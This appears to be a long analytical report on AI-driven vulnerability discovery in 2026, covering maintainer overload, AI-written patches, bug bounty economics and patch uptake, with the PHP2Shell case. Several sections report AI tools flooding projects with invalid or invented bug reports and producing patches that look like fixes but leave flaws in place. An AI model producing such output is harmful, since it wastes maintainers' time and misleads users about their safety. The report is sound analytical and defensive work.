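### A record year for vulnerabilities

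An evaluator's report joins a long queue. VulnCheck counted 93,450 CVE records published in 2026 by 9 November. Hendrix and Faler's total passed 100,000 only four days later, so the two counts must differ in method. Reports that never become public are increasing too. Evans (2026), in *Private vulnerability reporting is reshaping open source security on GitHub*, describes researchers using GitHub's private reporting channel "at record scale".

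Anthropic's 442 CVE numbers are about 0.5% of the year's records, and attackers are known to have used only two of the flaws. If Anthropic stopped reporting, most maintainers would notice little difference in the number of published flaws they have to follow.

A rise in published vulnerabilities is partly good news, because many of the records describe flaws that now have fixes. Companies with paid security staff have produced patches in large numbers. In spring 2026, according to Stenberg, Firefox's developers fixed 271 vulnerabilities and Oracle at least 450. Chrome's developers fixed 127, up from 30, and Apple at least 52, up from 20. Anthropic says it has fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own internal systems. That figure shows how much faster an organisation can move when it owns the code and pays the people who repair it, though these issues are not equivalent to vulnerabilities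 in published software.

Volunteer projects have no comparable reserve. *AI is adding to the review load on open-source projects* (Zorz, 2026) summarises a paper written for the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional body for computing. According to the paper, most projects let only a small group of trusted people accept changes. AI can increase the number of reports and proposed fixes almost without limit, while the group that has to judge them stays the same size. Money is also spread very unevenly. In 2024 the Linux Foundation took in $292 million, while the Apache Software Foundation, whose projects rely on volunteers, took in $2.4 million.

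### Sending 99 reports instead of thousands

In a pilot called Codename MDASH, GitHub and its owner Microsoft reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 private reports for the maintainers of six projects, according to Wolf and Cochran (2026) in *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes*. The projects were AutoGPT, Caddy, Express, FastMCP, ImageMagick and Netty, all of which had received money from a GitHub fund for securing open-source software.

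商傳媒's *開源維護者苦於抓漏 微軟攜手 GitHub 推修復建議試驗* (2026), a Taiwanese news report, describes the method. Microsoft's MAI Cyber model scanned the code, and GitHub's security researchers removed duplicate findings. Seven Microsoft researchers then tested the remaining findings by hand and worked out specific fixes before the team wrote to the maintainers. The manual work took about two days per project.

By 15 November, maintainers had fixed 55 of the 99 flaws, so they had accepted at least 55% of the reports. They had released 14 of the fixes. The other 44 reports may have been waiting, or maintainers may have rejected some of them.

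The security company Trail of Bits runs a larger programme that also proposes fixes. Its *Issues found* lists 2,036 reports across 70 codebases. Maintainers have merged fixes for 466 of these into the code, and another 213 fixes await a decision. The table compares the programmes with the CyberGym study, the only one of the four that set out to evaluate models.

| Programme | Reports | Fixed | Share |
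|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym, 2025 | 34 | 10 | 29% |
| Anthropic, 2 November 2026 | 5,087 | 629 | 12% |
| GitHub and Microsoft, 15 November 2026 | 99 | 55 | 56% |
| Trail of Bits, undated | 2,036 | 466 | 23% |

The pilot has by far the best result, but the comparison favours it. Its six projects had outside funding and were presumably willing to take part, whereas Anthropic wrote to 680 projects. The two may also define "fixed" differently. If Anthropic's 629 includes only released fixes, the pilot's comparable figure is 14 of 99, or 14%, barely above Anthropic's 12%. The pilot's reports were probably newer, though, so more releases should follow. Microsoft also had a reason to present the pilot favourably, because it announced a new version of its security model at the same time.

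Attackers may also be able to see the 41 unreleased fixes before users can install them, so anyone measuring a reporting programme should count released fixes separately.

The pilot's checking took little enough time per report that many evaluators could do the same. If the two days per project were one person's time, the checking took 12 working days across all six projects, or about one hour per report. If all seven researchers spent two days on every project, it took nearly seven hours per report. Both figures include the time spent on findings that never became reports.

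Maintainers in the pilot described different bottlenecks. A Netty maintainer said that finding flaws was no longer the difficulty, and that fixing them depended on the maintainers' limited time. At ImageMagick, reading and understanding a security report had usually taken 30 minutes to an hour, and reports with checked suggestions made the work much faster. In Stenberg's experience at curl, by contrast, assessment takes most of the time. An evaluator can ask a project's maintainers what kind of help they want.

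### Whether AI can write the fix

If models could also write reliable fixes, maintainers would have much less work. The security company 1Password tested whether they can in a study called FLAWED, short for "Fix Like Artifacts with Embedded Defects". Keith Hoodlet, one of its authors, explains the design in *Half of the AI patches don't work with Keith Hoodlet*, an interview with Bressers (2026).

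The team chose six severe, real vulnerabilities in open-source software, averaging above 9 on the standard 10-point scale, because defenders most want to fix such flaws quickly. All six were less than two months old when the work began in May 2026, so that models were unlikely to remember the real fixes. Earlier studies had often used flaws six to eighteen months old. The researchers also had to consider that a model could look up the maintainers' fix online.

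About half of the patches did not work, as the interview's title indicates. As the study's name suggests, a patch can look like a fix and persuade a busy reviewer while leaving the flaw in place. However, six flaws are a small sample, and even with many attempts at each, one or two unusually difficult flaws could change the overall rate a good deal.

Shi and colleagues got better results in CyberGym-E2E. Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 82.3% of the time when it did not have to find the flaw itself. Their test was easier in some respects, because memory errors produce a clear crash and the scripts accepted a few patches that did not fix the underlying mistake. These two differences could explain much of the gap between 50% and 82%.

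Maintainers have accepted AI-written fixes. Google says its CodeMender agent contributed 72 security fixes to open-source projects between April and October 2025, some to programs with millions of lines of code. This shows that AI can write good patches, but we can't calculate a success rate without knowing how many patches Google's staff discarded.

Whether a proposed patch saves time depends on how long it takes to review. Let *s* be the chance that the patch works, *w* the hours a maintainer would need to write a fix alone, and *r* the hours needed to review the proposed one. If a bad patch has no other cost, attaching it saves time on average when

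*s* × *w* > *r*

Suppose a maintainer needs four hours to write a fix and one hour to review a patch. A patch with a 50% chance of working saves an hour on average, and one with an 82% chance saves 2.3 hours. If the maintainer could have written the fix in 90 minutes, the patch with a 50% chance wastes 15 minutes on average. Attaching a patch to a report therefore helps more when the fix is hard to write, although models may also get those fixes wrong most often.

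A bad patch also does harm if the maintainer accepts it, because users will believe they are safe and attackers can study the failed repair to find the flaw. The evaluator should test the patch before sending it, and include the test so the maintainer can run it too. An evaluator without time to do this can still send the input that triggers the flaw. Anton Arapov of the OpenSSL Corporation told Pogorelec that a report with a working exploit is "basically job done for an engineer", because the engineer can verify it immediately.

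### Reducing the load on maintainers

Developers have tried three main remedies: letting maintainers opt in to scans, limiting the pace of reports, and attaching a proposed patch.

OSS Scanner is the largest attempt at opt-in reporting. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that the company had found over 29,000 candidate vulnerabilities in six months, but people had been able to review only about 6,000. Maintainers who join can say what to test, which inputs to treat as untrusted and how to rate severity, and they can pause the reports or leave.

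Consent matters because a maintainer who asked for unchecked findings has presumably set aside time for them. But the service moves the checking from Anthropic's paid firms to the maintainers. Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* (2026) acknowledges that many projects already have more reports than they can handle, and recommends the service to those that can keep up with verified ones. Projects with the least help will therefore get little from it. An important library with one overworked volunteer needs someone else to check the findings and repair the code.

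The Apache Software Foundation made better use of consent by inviting its projects to write threat models before it scanned 230 of its repositories with Mythos 5 in August 2026. A threat model describes what a program has to protect, whom it trusts and which risks it leaves to the people who run it. Committees from 75 projects took part, and the foundation's security team reviewed every document. The foundation's *Security scanning at Foundation scale* (2026) reports that scans with a reviewed threat model cost about a fifth less, because Mythos 5 didn't waste effort rediscovering deliberate design decisions.

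Curl's results showed that AI often finds mistakes without determining whether they matter, and the threat models address this weakness. Apache also ranked the findings by how people use the software and attached a separately reviewed patch to each. It says there were few false alarms, but it has not published numbers or a count of fixes, so the method's success is unproven. Writing a threat model takes time, although a project has to do most of that work only once.

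The simplest remedy is to limit the pace of reports. Anthropic decides when to contact maintainers based on the severity of the findings and how many reports they already have. This prevents a volunteer from receiving 50 reports in one morning, but it also leaves maintainers unaware of flaws that Anthropic knows about. At the assumed rate of two rediscoveries a year, a flaw left unreported for six months has a 63% chance of being found by someone else in that time.

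A slower pace is therefore reasonable only if the dangerous flaws are reported first, which requires a better judgement of severity than Claude's own rating. An evaluator could also tell the maintainer right away how many confirmed flaws are waiting and how serious they seem. The maintainer could then ask for more help, or for a particular report sooner, instead of learning about the backlog months later.

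Attaching a patch helps most when the evaluator also offers to revise it. A maintainer may reject a correct fix because it slows the program down or breaks something for existing users, and if nobody responds to the objection, the maintainer has to do the work. Funding should cover this follow-up as well as the first report.

This level of care is feasible for incidental findings. At the pilot's rates, checking the 9 zero-days that CyberGym found by accident and preparing fixes for them would take 9 to about 60 hours. The same work on OpenAI's 948 confirmed flaws in the Linux kernel would take 900 to 6,500 hours, or up to three or four years for one person.

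## What bug bounties pay for when AI does the searching

A bug bounty pays the person who finds a flaw, but the software's developers still have to check the report and write the fix. This worked well while finding flaws was the slow and expensive part. Between January and October 2026, curl, the file-sharing company Nextcloud, Google's open-source programme and a shared fund called the Internet Bug Bounty stopped paying for new reports. Each blamed the number or quality of the reports.

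### What a bounty buys

Bug bounty programs have to compete with other buyers. Someone who finds a serious flaw in a browser can sell it to a broker, whose customers want to break into other people's devices. Google's *Chrome Vulnerability Reward Program (VRP) News and FAQ* acknowledges that such buyers may pay more. Instead, it appeals to hunters' consciences by warning that a buyer may use the flaw against activists and dissidents, and it offers public credit and a quick fix.

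Economists were sceptical of early markets for flaws. Kannan and Telang (2005), in *Market for Software Vulnerabilities? Think Again*, compared a public coordinator, which receives reports for free and warns everybody, with a firm that buys flaws and warns only its subscribers. In their model the firm almost always produces a worse result, because it gains from leaking information that hurts people who haven't subscribed. Most of today's bounties avoid this problem because the buyer makes the software and wants the flaw fixed.

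Bounties were also cheap. Finifter, Akhawe and Wagner (2013), in *An Empirical Study of Vulnerability Rewards Programs*, examined three years of rewards for two browsers. Google paid about $580,000 for 501 flaws in Chrome, and Mozilla paid about $570,000 for 190 in Firefox. Each sum was close to the cost of employing one security engineer, and each program accounted for roughly a quarter of the vulnerabilities fixed in released versions of its browser. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, summarise other research that found bounties often cost less than in-house security work. Rewards are only part of the cost, though, because staff also have to read the reports that earn nothing.

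*Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?* (Maillart et al., 2017) explains why inviting a crowd of hunters usually works better than hiring a few excellent ones. One hunter's chance of finding another flaw in the same program falls quickly, and a higher reward rarely makes up for it. Hunters therefore tend to move on to newly opened programmes, where the easy flaws are still available. A newcomer with different skills can find flaws that the first hunter would have missed.

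Adding AI models to a bug search may not help as much as adding people. *What human hackers still do better than AI, according to HackerOne's CEO* (Zorz, 2026) reports Kara Sprague's argument that models trained on similar data and pointed at the same targets offer less variety than a crowd of people. Sprague runs HackerOne, a bounty platform whose business depends on human hunters. But the overlap in CyberGym, where one OpenAI model found four of the seven new flaws that another found, is consistent with the argument.

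### When a bad report still pays

Cheap searching changes which reports are worth sending. Suppose a project pays $1,000 for a valid report, which is close to the going rate. In its annual research report, HackerOne (2026) counted $89.1 million in payouts and 92,194 valid reports for the year to June 2026, or about $966 per valid report.

Suppose also that:

- producing and submitting a report costs the sender $5, including the model run;
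- checking a report takes the project four hours at $75 an hour, or $300;
- learning of a real flaw is worth $4,000 to the project and its users, after the cost of fixing it.

The $5 is generous to the project, since Contrast Security estimated that a scan cost about nine cents per finding. The hourly wage is close to the $72 implied by the same estimate. Four hours is at the low end of Stenberg's "hours to days".

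If *q* is the chance that a report is valid, the sender gains an average of 1,000*q* − 5 per report, and the project gains an average of 3,000*q* − 300. The table shows the results for 100 reports.

| Valid reports out of 100 | Sender's profit | Project's gain or loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $500 | −$27,000 |
| 5 | $4,500 | −$15,000 |
| 10 | $9,500 | $0 |
| 30 | $29,500 | $60,000 |

The sender breaks even when one report in 200 is valid, but the project breaks even only when one in ten is. Between those rates, the sender has good reason to keep sending reports even though the project would be better off without them.

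If a bounty paid $1,000, a human hunter who spent ten hours on each report, at $50 an hour, would have to be right half the time to break even. Some hunters sent doubtful reports because they had already done the work, but nobody could make a living that way. The time it took to produce a report therefore protected the project from most weak ones.

The sender in this example also has no reason to check findings before sending them. If 5% of findings are valid and checking each one costs $300, a sender who checked them all would spend $6,100 per valid report and earn $1,000. Sending everything and letting the project check it for free is far more profitable. Confirmed flaws can still be expensive even when raw findings are cheap. OpenAI's search of the Linux kernel cost about $1,270 in computing per confirmed vulnerability, more than HackerOne's customers paid for an average valid report.

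More accurate reports don't fully solve the problem, because what a project gains also depends on how much the flaws matter. If finding a typical flaw is worth only $500 to the project, 60% of reports have to be valid just to cover the cost of checking them, even with no bounty. A report is also worth less if the project would soon have found the flaw itself. Google's Chrome bounty program, for example, pays nothing for a flaw that the company's own automated testing finds within 48 hours of the report. As more projects run AI models on their own code, more outside reports will lose value in this way.

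### How curl stopped paying

The curl project tried to discourage careless reports before it stopped paying bounties at the end of January 2026. According to LWN, Stenberg added a question asking whether the reporter had used AI. People answered honestly for three or four reports and then stopped admitting it. Banning people failed because they could open a new account the next day. Public shaming had some effect, but too little.

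Stenberg had never objected to AI itself, and *curl Removes Bug Bounties* (2026) mentions more than a hundred good AI-assisted reports that led to corrections. He also recognized the drawback of ending the bounty, telling Computer Weekly that full-time bug hunters "focus on projects that pay" and that he had seen the bounty as a luxury that let curl compete for their time.

The worthless reports largely disappeared, but the workload remained. Around March 2026, by Stenberg's dating, a large volume of competent reports began to arrive, which he calls "high quality chaos". It is hard to say how much ending the bounty helped, because the models improved at about the same time, and that alone could explain the better reports. Ending the bounty probably drove away some people who were only after money. But the number of reports recovered within weeks without any payment, so many people must now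 find searching easy enough to do for credit, curiosity or practice.

A project that stops paying bounties therefore saves money but may not save much time. In the worked example, removing the bounty lowers the project's break-even point only from 10% valid reports to 7.5%.

### Less for routine flaws, more for rare ones

Node.js' *New HackerOne Signal Requirement for Vulnerability Reports* (2026) says the JavaScript platform's team also received more reports than it could handle, with more than 30 arriving between 15 December and 15 January. At four hours each, checking 30 reports would take 120 hours, or about three-quarters of a full-time job for that month.

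Node.js then lost the funding for its bounty, which came from the Internet Bug Bounty. Companies had paid into this fund since 2013 to reward people who found flaws in shared open-source software. HackerOne (2026), which runs the fund, stopped accepting submissions on 27 March because AI-assisted discovery was outpacing the projects' ability to fix flaws. Node.js' *Security Bug Bounty Program Paused Due to Loss of Funding* explains that the volunteer project has no budget of its own for rewards, though the project still accepts reports.

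Commercial platforms faced the same pressure. Submissions to Bugcrowd more than quadrupled during three weeks in March, and most were false alarms or low-quality AI findings, according to Computing's *Bug bounty platforms battle rise in AI-slop reports*. Nextcloud paused its bounty in April. On 1 October Google stopped accepting reports of flaws in its own open-source products until 2027, saying that the vast majority of automated submissions were invalid (Poireault, 2026, *Google Suspends Open-Source Bug Bounty Due to AI Vulnerability Reports*). Google had complained of invented bugs as early as March (Keverenge, 2026, *Google praised AI for finding bugs*).

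Programmes that kept paying have mostly cut rewards for routine flaws and kept or raised them for rare ones. SecurityWeek's *Google Adjusts Bug Bounties* reports that Google cut some Chrome rewards to about a tenth of their former level but raised Android's top reward from $1 million to $1.5 million. The Android programme now favours flaws that are hard for AI tools to detect. *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a similar increase in OpenAI's top reward. GitHub now has two reward scales, a public one and a higher one for invited researchers with a good record (GitHub, 2026).

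| Programme | Lowest or base reward | Top reward |
|---|---|---|
| Chrome | $500 for a memory error, before multipliers | $250,000 for a complete attack, before bonuses |
| Android and Google devices | Varies | $1.5 million |
| GitHub, public | $250 | $10,000 |
| GitHub, invited researchers | $1,000 | More than $30,000 |
| OpenAI | Varies | $172,000 |
| Google open source, suspended | $100 | $31,337 |
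| curl and Node.js | Nothing | Nothing |

Under the new Chrome rules, Google also asks for a short report with an input that reproduces the failure, which is much harder to fake than a written explanation. Google used to value careful explanations, but AI can now write them easily, and Google's own tools can explain a bug and suggest a fix.

The market as a whole has not shrunk despite these changes. HackerOne's payouts rose by 10% from the $81 million it paid in the year to June 2025, and valid reports rose by about 9% from the 84,900 in its *Hacker-Powered Security Report 2025/2026*, so the average payment per valid report hardly changed. Google paid a record $17.1 million in 2025 and expected to pay more in 2026, even with lower rewards for individual Chrome bugs.

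The companies that run these programmes also struggle to fix flaws, although most have paid security staff. HackerOne reports that the average time to resolve a flaw fell from 135 days to 62 over two years, yet the number of valid reports still open rose by 131%.

### AI systems that hunt for bounties

Some bounty hunters are now AI systems. In June 2025 an autonomous testing system from XBOW, a security start-up, reached first place on HackerOne's US leaderboard, although XBOW's staff reviewed its findings before submitting them. According to Red Hot Cyber, HackerOne validated more than 560 reports from autonomous agents in 2025, under 1% of the platform's valid reports that year.

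The small share understates how much AI contributes, because a person who finds a flaw with a model's help counts as a human hunter. In the survey that Red Hot Cyber describes, 70% of 1,820 researchers said they used AI tools. The share also doesn't show how many invalid reports came from agents. To judge whether an AI hunter helps a programme, the programme's owner would need to know how many of the hunter's reports were wrong and how long people spent rejecting them.

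A company that sells an AI bug hunter may not need the bounties to cover its costs. A place on a leaderboard is good advertising, and investors and customers can understand it more easily than a benchmark score. That gives the company a reason to look for flaws that are quick to find and count towards its rank, even if they matter little to users. But its name is on every report, so it has more to lose from sending bad ones than somebody with a new account.

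### Making weak reports cost more

One remedy is to have the sender pay a deposit, which the project keeps if it rejects the report as invalid. In the worked example, the sender and project together spend $305 on each report, and a valid one is worth $4,000, so reports are worthwhile overall when at least 7.6% are valid. A deposit of about $77 makes both sides break even at that rate.

Deposits have practical problems. The project decides whether a report is valid, and it gains money by rejecting it. A student who can't afford to lose $77 may not report a real flaw. An evaluator with 100 confirmed findings would have to deposit $7,700 to report them, even though the reports help the projects. A neutral judge and exemptions for trusted senders would help, but someone would have to pay for them.

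GitHub and Node.js rely on reputation instead. HackerOne gives each researcher a "signal" score based on whether their past reports were valid, and programmes can turn away researchers who score below a threshold. A newcomer to GitHub's public programme gets up to four submissions to build a record. Unlike with a deposit, a beginner risks no money. But four reports, each with a 5% chance of being valid, are worth $180 to the sender in the example, so the limit works only if people can't easily open new accounts.

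Reputation limits also exclude honest newcomers. Since 19 February 2026, researchers without a HackerOne score have had to contact Node.js security staff on a chat service instead of reporting flaws through the platform. A university group that found its first real flaw during an evaluation would also have to use the chat service. Projects with such limits could exempt reports that include an input that triggers the flaw, since a machine can test those with little effort.

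Paying for fixes seems a more direct answer to the shortage of repairs. The Internet Bug Bounty already did this in part, by paying only after a project had fixed and published the flaw and giving the project 20% of the reward. But on a $1,000 reward, the project gets only $200. If one report in ten is valid, that averages $20 per report received, while checking each report costs $300. The fund's experience suggests that a small share for maintainers doesn't solve the problem.

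Google also pays hunters for repairs. It directed people from its suspended open-source programme to a separate scheme that rewards patches, and Android now gives hunters a strong incentive to propose one. Chrome's published rules offer a $500 to $2,000 bonus for a patch that its developers use, although the latest news on that page dates from 2024. When a programme pays only for accepted patches, people who send bad ones go unpaid, but maintainers still have to review them, and about half of the AI-written patches in 1Password's test did not work. Without some limit on submissions, a patch reward could therefore leave maintainers sorting through weak patches instead of weak reports.

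AI may also reduce the cost of checking. CoinLab's *Bug bounty platforms use AI to triage a flood of AI-made reports* (2026) says that HackenProof, a bounty platform for cryptocurrency software, handles 70% of submissions without a person and aims for 85% by the end of the year. If a project could automate 70% of its checking at almost no cost, its average cost of checking a report would fall from $300 to $90, and it would break even if 3% of reports were valid. This assumes that the filter never rejects a valid report. People submitting reports could also use similar tools to learn which ones get through.

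The most promising remedy is for AI developers to pay the people who receive the reports. Checking all 5,087 of Anthropic's reports at $300 each would cost about $1.5 million, under 2% of the value of the initiative the company announced with Mythos Preview. Model access, which Anthropic offered to open-source projects through the Linux Foundation, is less useful to an overloaded project. It can help with writing fixes, but it also produces more findings for the same few people to judge.

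Funding of this kind already exists on a smaller scale. The OpenJS Foundation (2026), which supports Node.js and other JavaScript projects, coordinated two Node.js releases that addressed 17 CVE-numbered flaws between December 2025 and March 2026. This work had funding from Alpha-Omega, a fund for open-source security, and didn't depend on the bounty. The money should preferably go through an independent fund like this, so that maintainers don't feel obliged to accept their sponsor's reports. It also has to arrive early, because a new person needs months to learn a complicated program well enough to repair it.

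### Whether evaluators should take the money

If an evaluation finds a flaw in a product with a bounty, the evaluator could claim the bounty and spend the money on triage, but bounties would rarely cover the cost of the evaluation itself. At HackerOne's average payout, the nine zero-days found by accident in CyberGym would have earned about $8,700, while model access cost more than $40,000. Most of the nine were in open-source projects that may pay nothing.

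Vendors offer bounties to prompt searches that would not otherwise happen. An evaluator has already paid for its search to measure a model, so the reward uncovers no extra flaws. The reward may pay for better checking, which has some value, but the vendor could get more checking by funding it directly.

Taking bounty money also creates a conflict of interest. An evaluator funded partly by bounties has a reason to choose targets that pay well, exaggerate severity and delay a report until it has a more valuable exploit. All of these could distort the measurement of the model, and readers could reasonably wonder whether the tasks were chosen to test the model or to earn money.

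Chrome's rules deny a reward to anyone who privately discloses a flaw to a third party for a purpose other than fixing it. An outside evaluator normally tells the AI developer what its model found, as evidence of capability, and Google might deny a reward on that basis.

The simplest policy is for evaluators to decline any bounty. If a vendor insists on paying, the evaluator could ask it to send the money to the maintainers of the open-source components it uses. An evaluator that needs bounties to fund triage should publish what it receives and keep the people who choose targets separate from those who claim rewards. Even evaluators that don't want the money should read a programme's rules, because the rules also define what testing the owner permits.

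Free reports could hurt human bounty hunters. Chrome pays only the first person to send a usable report, so a hunter can lose the reward for weeks of work if an evaluator reports the same flaw first. The effect is tiny while evaluations find a few dozen flaws a year and HackerOne alone handles over 90,000 valid reports. Mass searches could have a larger effect. Anthropic's 5,087 reports equal about 6% of HackerOne's yearly total, although many went to projects that never offered a bounty.

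Bug hunters are already moving to work that models do less well. In HackerOne's 2026 survey, 68% said AI had pushed them towards more complex bugs with higher rewards. Many now look for flaws in how a business operates, such as a refund process that a customer can abuse, which few capability evaluations test for. Experienced hunters may therefore lose little income to free reports from evaluators.

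Beginners have more to lose, because they usually learn on routine flaws. Under GitHub's rules, a researcher can earn an invitation to the better-paid programme with seven low-severity findings, worth $1,750 in total at public rates. If models find most of those first, fewer people will get the practice and the record they need to progress. According to its *VRP 2025 Year in Review*, Google rewarded just over 700 people for 2025. They received about $24,000 each on average, so even a small fall in income could persuade some to do something else. If Sprague is right that models tend to miss the same flaws, software makers will need these researchers most for the flaws that no evaluation finds.

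## How slowly patches reach self-hosted software

Users of self-hosted software maintain their own machines, so each one has to hear about a fix, find time to install it and check that everything still works. This makes the fourth premise, that fixes reach users before attackers do, much harder to meet than for a hosted service, which its operator updates once for everyone.

Many programs fall between the two. A small shop may rent space from a hosting company that updates PHP for thousands of customers at once, but the shop's owner still has to update the add-ons. To predict how fast a fix will spread, an evaluator needs to know who installs the updates.

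### The uptake curve and its half-life

Patch uptake is the share of running copies that have the fix. Plotted against the days since release, it starts near zero, climbs, and usually flattens out before it reaches 100%. The half-life is the time it takes for half of the vulnerable copies to disappear. If every copy still waiting has the same chance of getting the update each day, the share still exposed after *t* days, with a half-life of *h* days, is

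*exposed share* = 2^(−*t*/*h*)

With a half-life of 30 days, the exponent after five days is −5/30, and about 89% of copies remain exposed.

| Half-life | After 1 day | After 5 days | After 30 days | After 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 91% | 61% | 5% | Under 0.1% |
| 30 days | 98% | 89% | 50% | 13% |
| 90 days | 99% | 96% | 79% | 50% |

Suppose 300 libraries run the invented loan program from the first section, and the number still running the old version halves every 30 days after the patch is released. When the stranger posts a working exploit four days after the release, about 274 libraries are still running the old version.

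### What researchers have measured

In practice, the share of servers left unpatched rarely halves at regular intervals. In *The Matter of Heartbleed* (2014), Durumeric and colleagues studied Heartbleed, an OpenSSL flaw that let outsiders read parts of a server's memory. They estimated that between 24% and 55% of popular websites with encrypted connections were vulnerable at first. Their repeated scans of the million most visited sites found that 11% of those with encrypted connections were still vulnerable two days after disclosure, and about 3% were almost two months after.

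Even on the lower starting estimate, owners fixed more than half of the vulnerable sites in the first two days. The share still vulnerable then took nearly two months to fall from 11% to 3%, halving about once a month on average, though most of that progress came in the first two weeks. A few attentive owners with good staff can make early patching look fast while the rest patch very little. Heartbleed was front-page news, so fixes for ordinary flaws probably spread more slowly. Attackers first tried to exploit Heartbleed within 24 hours of its disclosure.

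Scans of this kind can't detect programs on personal computers, such as browsers and document readers. Nappa and colleagues traced patches for 1,593 vulnerabilities in ten popular programs of this type in *The Attack of the Clones* (2015), using records that the security company Symantec had collected from 8.4 million computers over five years. In the median case, no more than 14% of vulnerable computers had the patch when an exploit appeared. Only 28% of the patches reached 95% of the vulnerable computers within the five years. Programs that updated themselves did significantly better.

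Both studies are more than ten years old, so their exact rates are a poor guide to 2026, but the reasons owners wait have not gone away. OpenSSF's *The AI Security Gap Hiding in Software Maintenance* (2026) describes a Linux Foundation survey of 308 people who work on security in companies and open-source projects. The most common reason for postponing a fix was the risk of breaking something (28%), followed by lack of time (22%). Among teams with a dedicated role for AI threats, 43% fixed most new alerts right away, compared with 23% of other teams. The answers are self-reported, and the article's author runs a company that helped pay for the survey, but security staff have little obvious reason to exaggerate how long they leave known flaws unfixed.

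### Why a fix helps attackers, and how fast they act

A patch usually changes a small part of a program, so anyone who compares the old and new versions can see roughly where the flaw was. With open-source software the comparison takes seconds, and the developer may have explained the flaw in a note on the change. Closed software takes more skill because only the finished programs can be compared, though models can now do much of that work. Lee's Firefox exploits cost about $1,000 each, which gives an idea of the price.

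Maintainers sometimes describe a security fix vaguely, hoping attackers will overlook it. This probably slows owners more than it slows attackers, who read the code, because an owner with 40 updates waiting relies on the descriptions to decide which are urgent.

In several recent cases, attackers acted within hours of a flaw's disclosure, or even before it. Online shops that used Magento came under attack within hours of a flaw's publication in March 2026, according to MacDonald's *Magento PolyShell* (2026). Elastic's *wp2shell hits WordPress* (2026) reports a similar delay before exploit tools for WordPress appeared online in July. MacDonald's *Field Notes* records 17 days of quiet probing of cPanel, a program for managing web hosting, before the vendor disclosed the flaw.

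| Software | Flaw became public | First sign of attackers |
|---|---|---|
| OpenSSL (Heartbleed) | April 2014 | Attempts within 24 hours |
| Magento | 23 March 2026 | Attacks within hours |
| cPanel | Late April 2026 | Probing began 17 days earlier |
| WordPress | 17 July 2026 | Exploit tools within hours, scanning at once |
| PHP | 21 October 2026 | Attempts began four days earlier |

These cases are well known, and nobody keeps similar records of flaws that attackers ignore. Of the 442 CVE numbers that Garrity linked to Anthropic's findings, attackers are known to have used two. But when attackers do want to use a flaw, owners can't count on having even a day to patch it. Owners in the cPanel and PHP cases couldn't safely wait for details to leak either, because someone was already trying to exploit the flaws.

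### The PHP flaws of October 2026

According to Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security*, PHP runs about 70% of websites, and the two flaws known as PHP2Shell had been in it for more than a decade. Under the right conditions, the flaws let an outsider run code on a server without logging in.

The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) gives the fullest account of how the reports arrived. On 30 July 2026, the security firm Calif began a new audit under Patch the Planet, an OpenAI programme for securing open-source software. An audit about two years earlier had already led PHP's developers to the underlying problem. On 11 August, Calif reported a working attack with the same root cause, and OpenAI independently reported that cause the same day. Wiz sent the third report on 24 August, and PHP's developers were already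 working on the problem during the four weeks that Wiz waited for an acknowledgement.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 11 August | Calif and OpenAI report the same root cause |
| 24 August | Wiz reports another way to attack it |
| 18 September | OpenAI reports more ways |
| 17 October | Attackers make their first recorded attempts |
| 20 October | The leak begins, at about 15:00 UTC |
| 21 October | PHP releases the fixes |
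| 22 October | Originally planned release date |
| 23 October | A further flaw becomes public |
| 19 November | PHP fixes seven more critical flaws |

The fix took 71 days from the first August reports. The Foundation calls the longer delay, dating back to 2024, a structural failure, and the security team has since begun allowing majority decisions.

The plan was to supply fixes to the largest web hosts before the public release, so that a few companies could protect many sites at once. It broke down when word of the flaws got out in several places on the same day. *What the PHP2Shell rumors got wrong, from inside the PHP security team* (Daubois, 2026) describes an anonymous post on the technology forum Hacker News, screenshots that remained after the post was gone, a short video and a picture of an attack tool. The security company watchTowr then publicly confirmed that the flaws were real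 and posted both CVE numbers.

The rumours were accurate about the severity, but most of the details an owner needed were wrong. People repeatedly suggested one setting as the fix and didn't mention the actual stopgap. PHP's developers publicly announced the earlier release about a day in advance.

Despite the leak, Whittaker thinks the embargo largely held and probably saved many servers. That seems fair if the aim was to give the big hosts time to prepare, since they had weeks. The embargo seems to have helped small owners less, since they weren't in the disclosure group and learned of the flaws from the rumours.

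#### Installing the fix

On release day, operators had to work out whether they ran PHP, where to get the update, and how to tell whether it had worked, according to InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026). The fixes came in four versions, one for each officially supported branch of PHP. Operators still on version 8.1 or older got no official fix, as Censys' *PHP2Shell Exposure Tracker* notes. They had to move to a newer branch, which can break old websites, or rely on a fix from their operating system's supplier.

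Censys, a company that scans the internet, tracks uptake by recording the PHP version that each public service reports. It counts a service as patched when a scan first finds a fixed version where an earlier scan found a vulnerable one. These version numbers can mislead. A fully patched machine running Ubuntu 24.04, a common version of Linux, still gives its PHP version as 8.3.6, according to *PHP2Shell* (sonic0002, 2026), while the official fix for that branch is 8.3.36. Ubuntu's developers copy security fixes into the older version so that nothing else changes, and a simple scan would count the machine as vulnerable. An owner can also wrongly believe a server is patched after installing the new version without restarting the server, which goes on running the old code.

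The day after the release, Arghire reported that many servers were running outdated versions. At the end of October, Whittaker reported that millions of websites and servers were still unpatched.

#### The attacks that followed

Mass scanning began shortly after the fixes came out. By 22 October Cloudflare, a company that shields websites from attack, had counted millions of attempts. Constantin (2026), in *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says*, reports that German, Dutch and Japanese officials knew of none that had worked. The flaws still disrupted Japan's banks, which went offline before any break-in had been confirmed.

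SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* reports that by the morning of 26 October, a laboratory in Delft had recorded more than 50,000 attack requests on its decoy servers and other monitoring equipment, from over 600 addresses in 70 countries. Of those addresses, 171 had gone beyond probing and were sending code. Adel Karimi, a researcher at the AI company Perplexity, recorded 35 successful attacks on an unpatched decoy that Karimi had deliberately set up to favour the attacker. No victim had yet been publicly confirmed. Unit 42, the research arm of Palo Alto Networks, had linked an attack on a European government agency to the flaws but withdrew the claim two days later because it couldn't confirm how the attackers got in.

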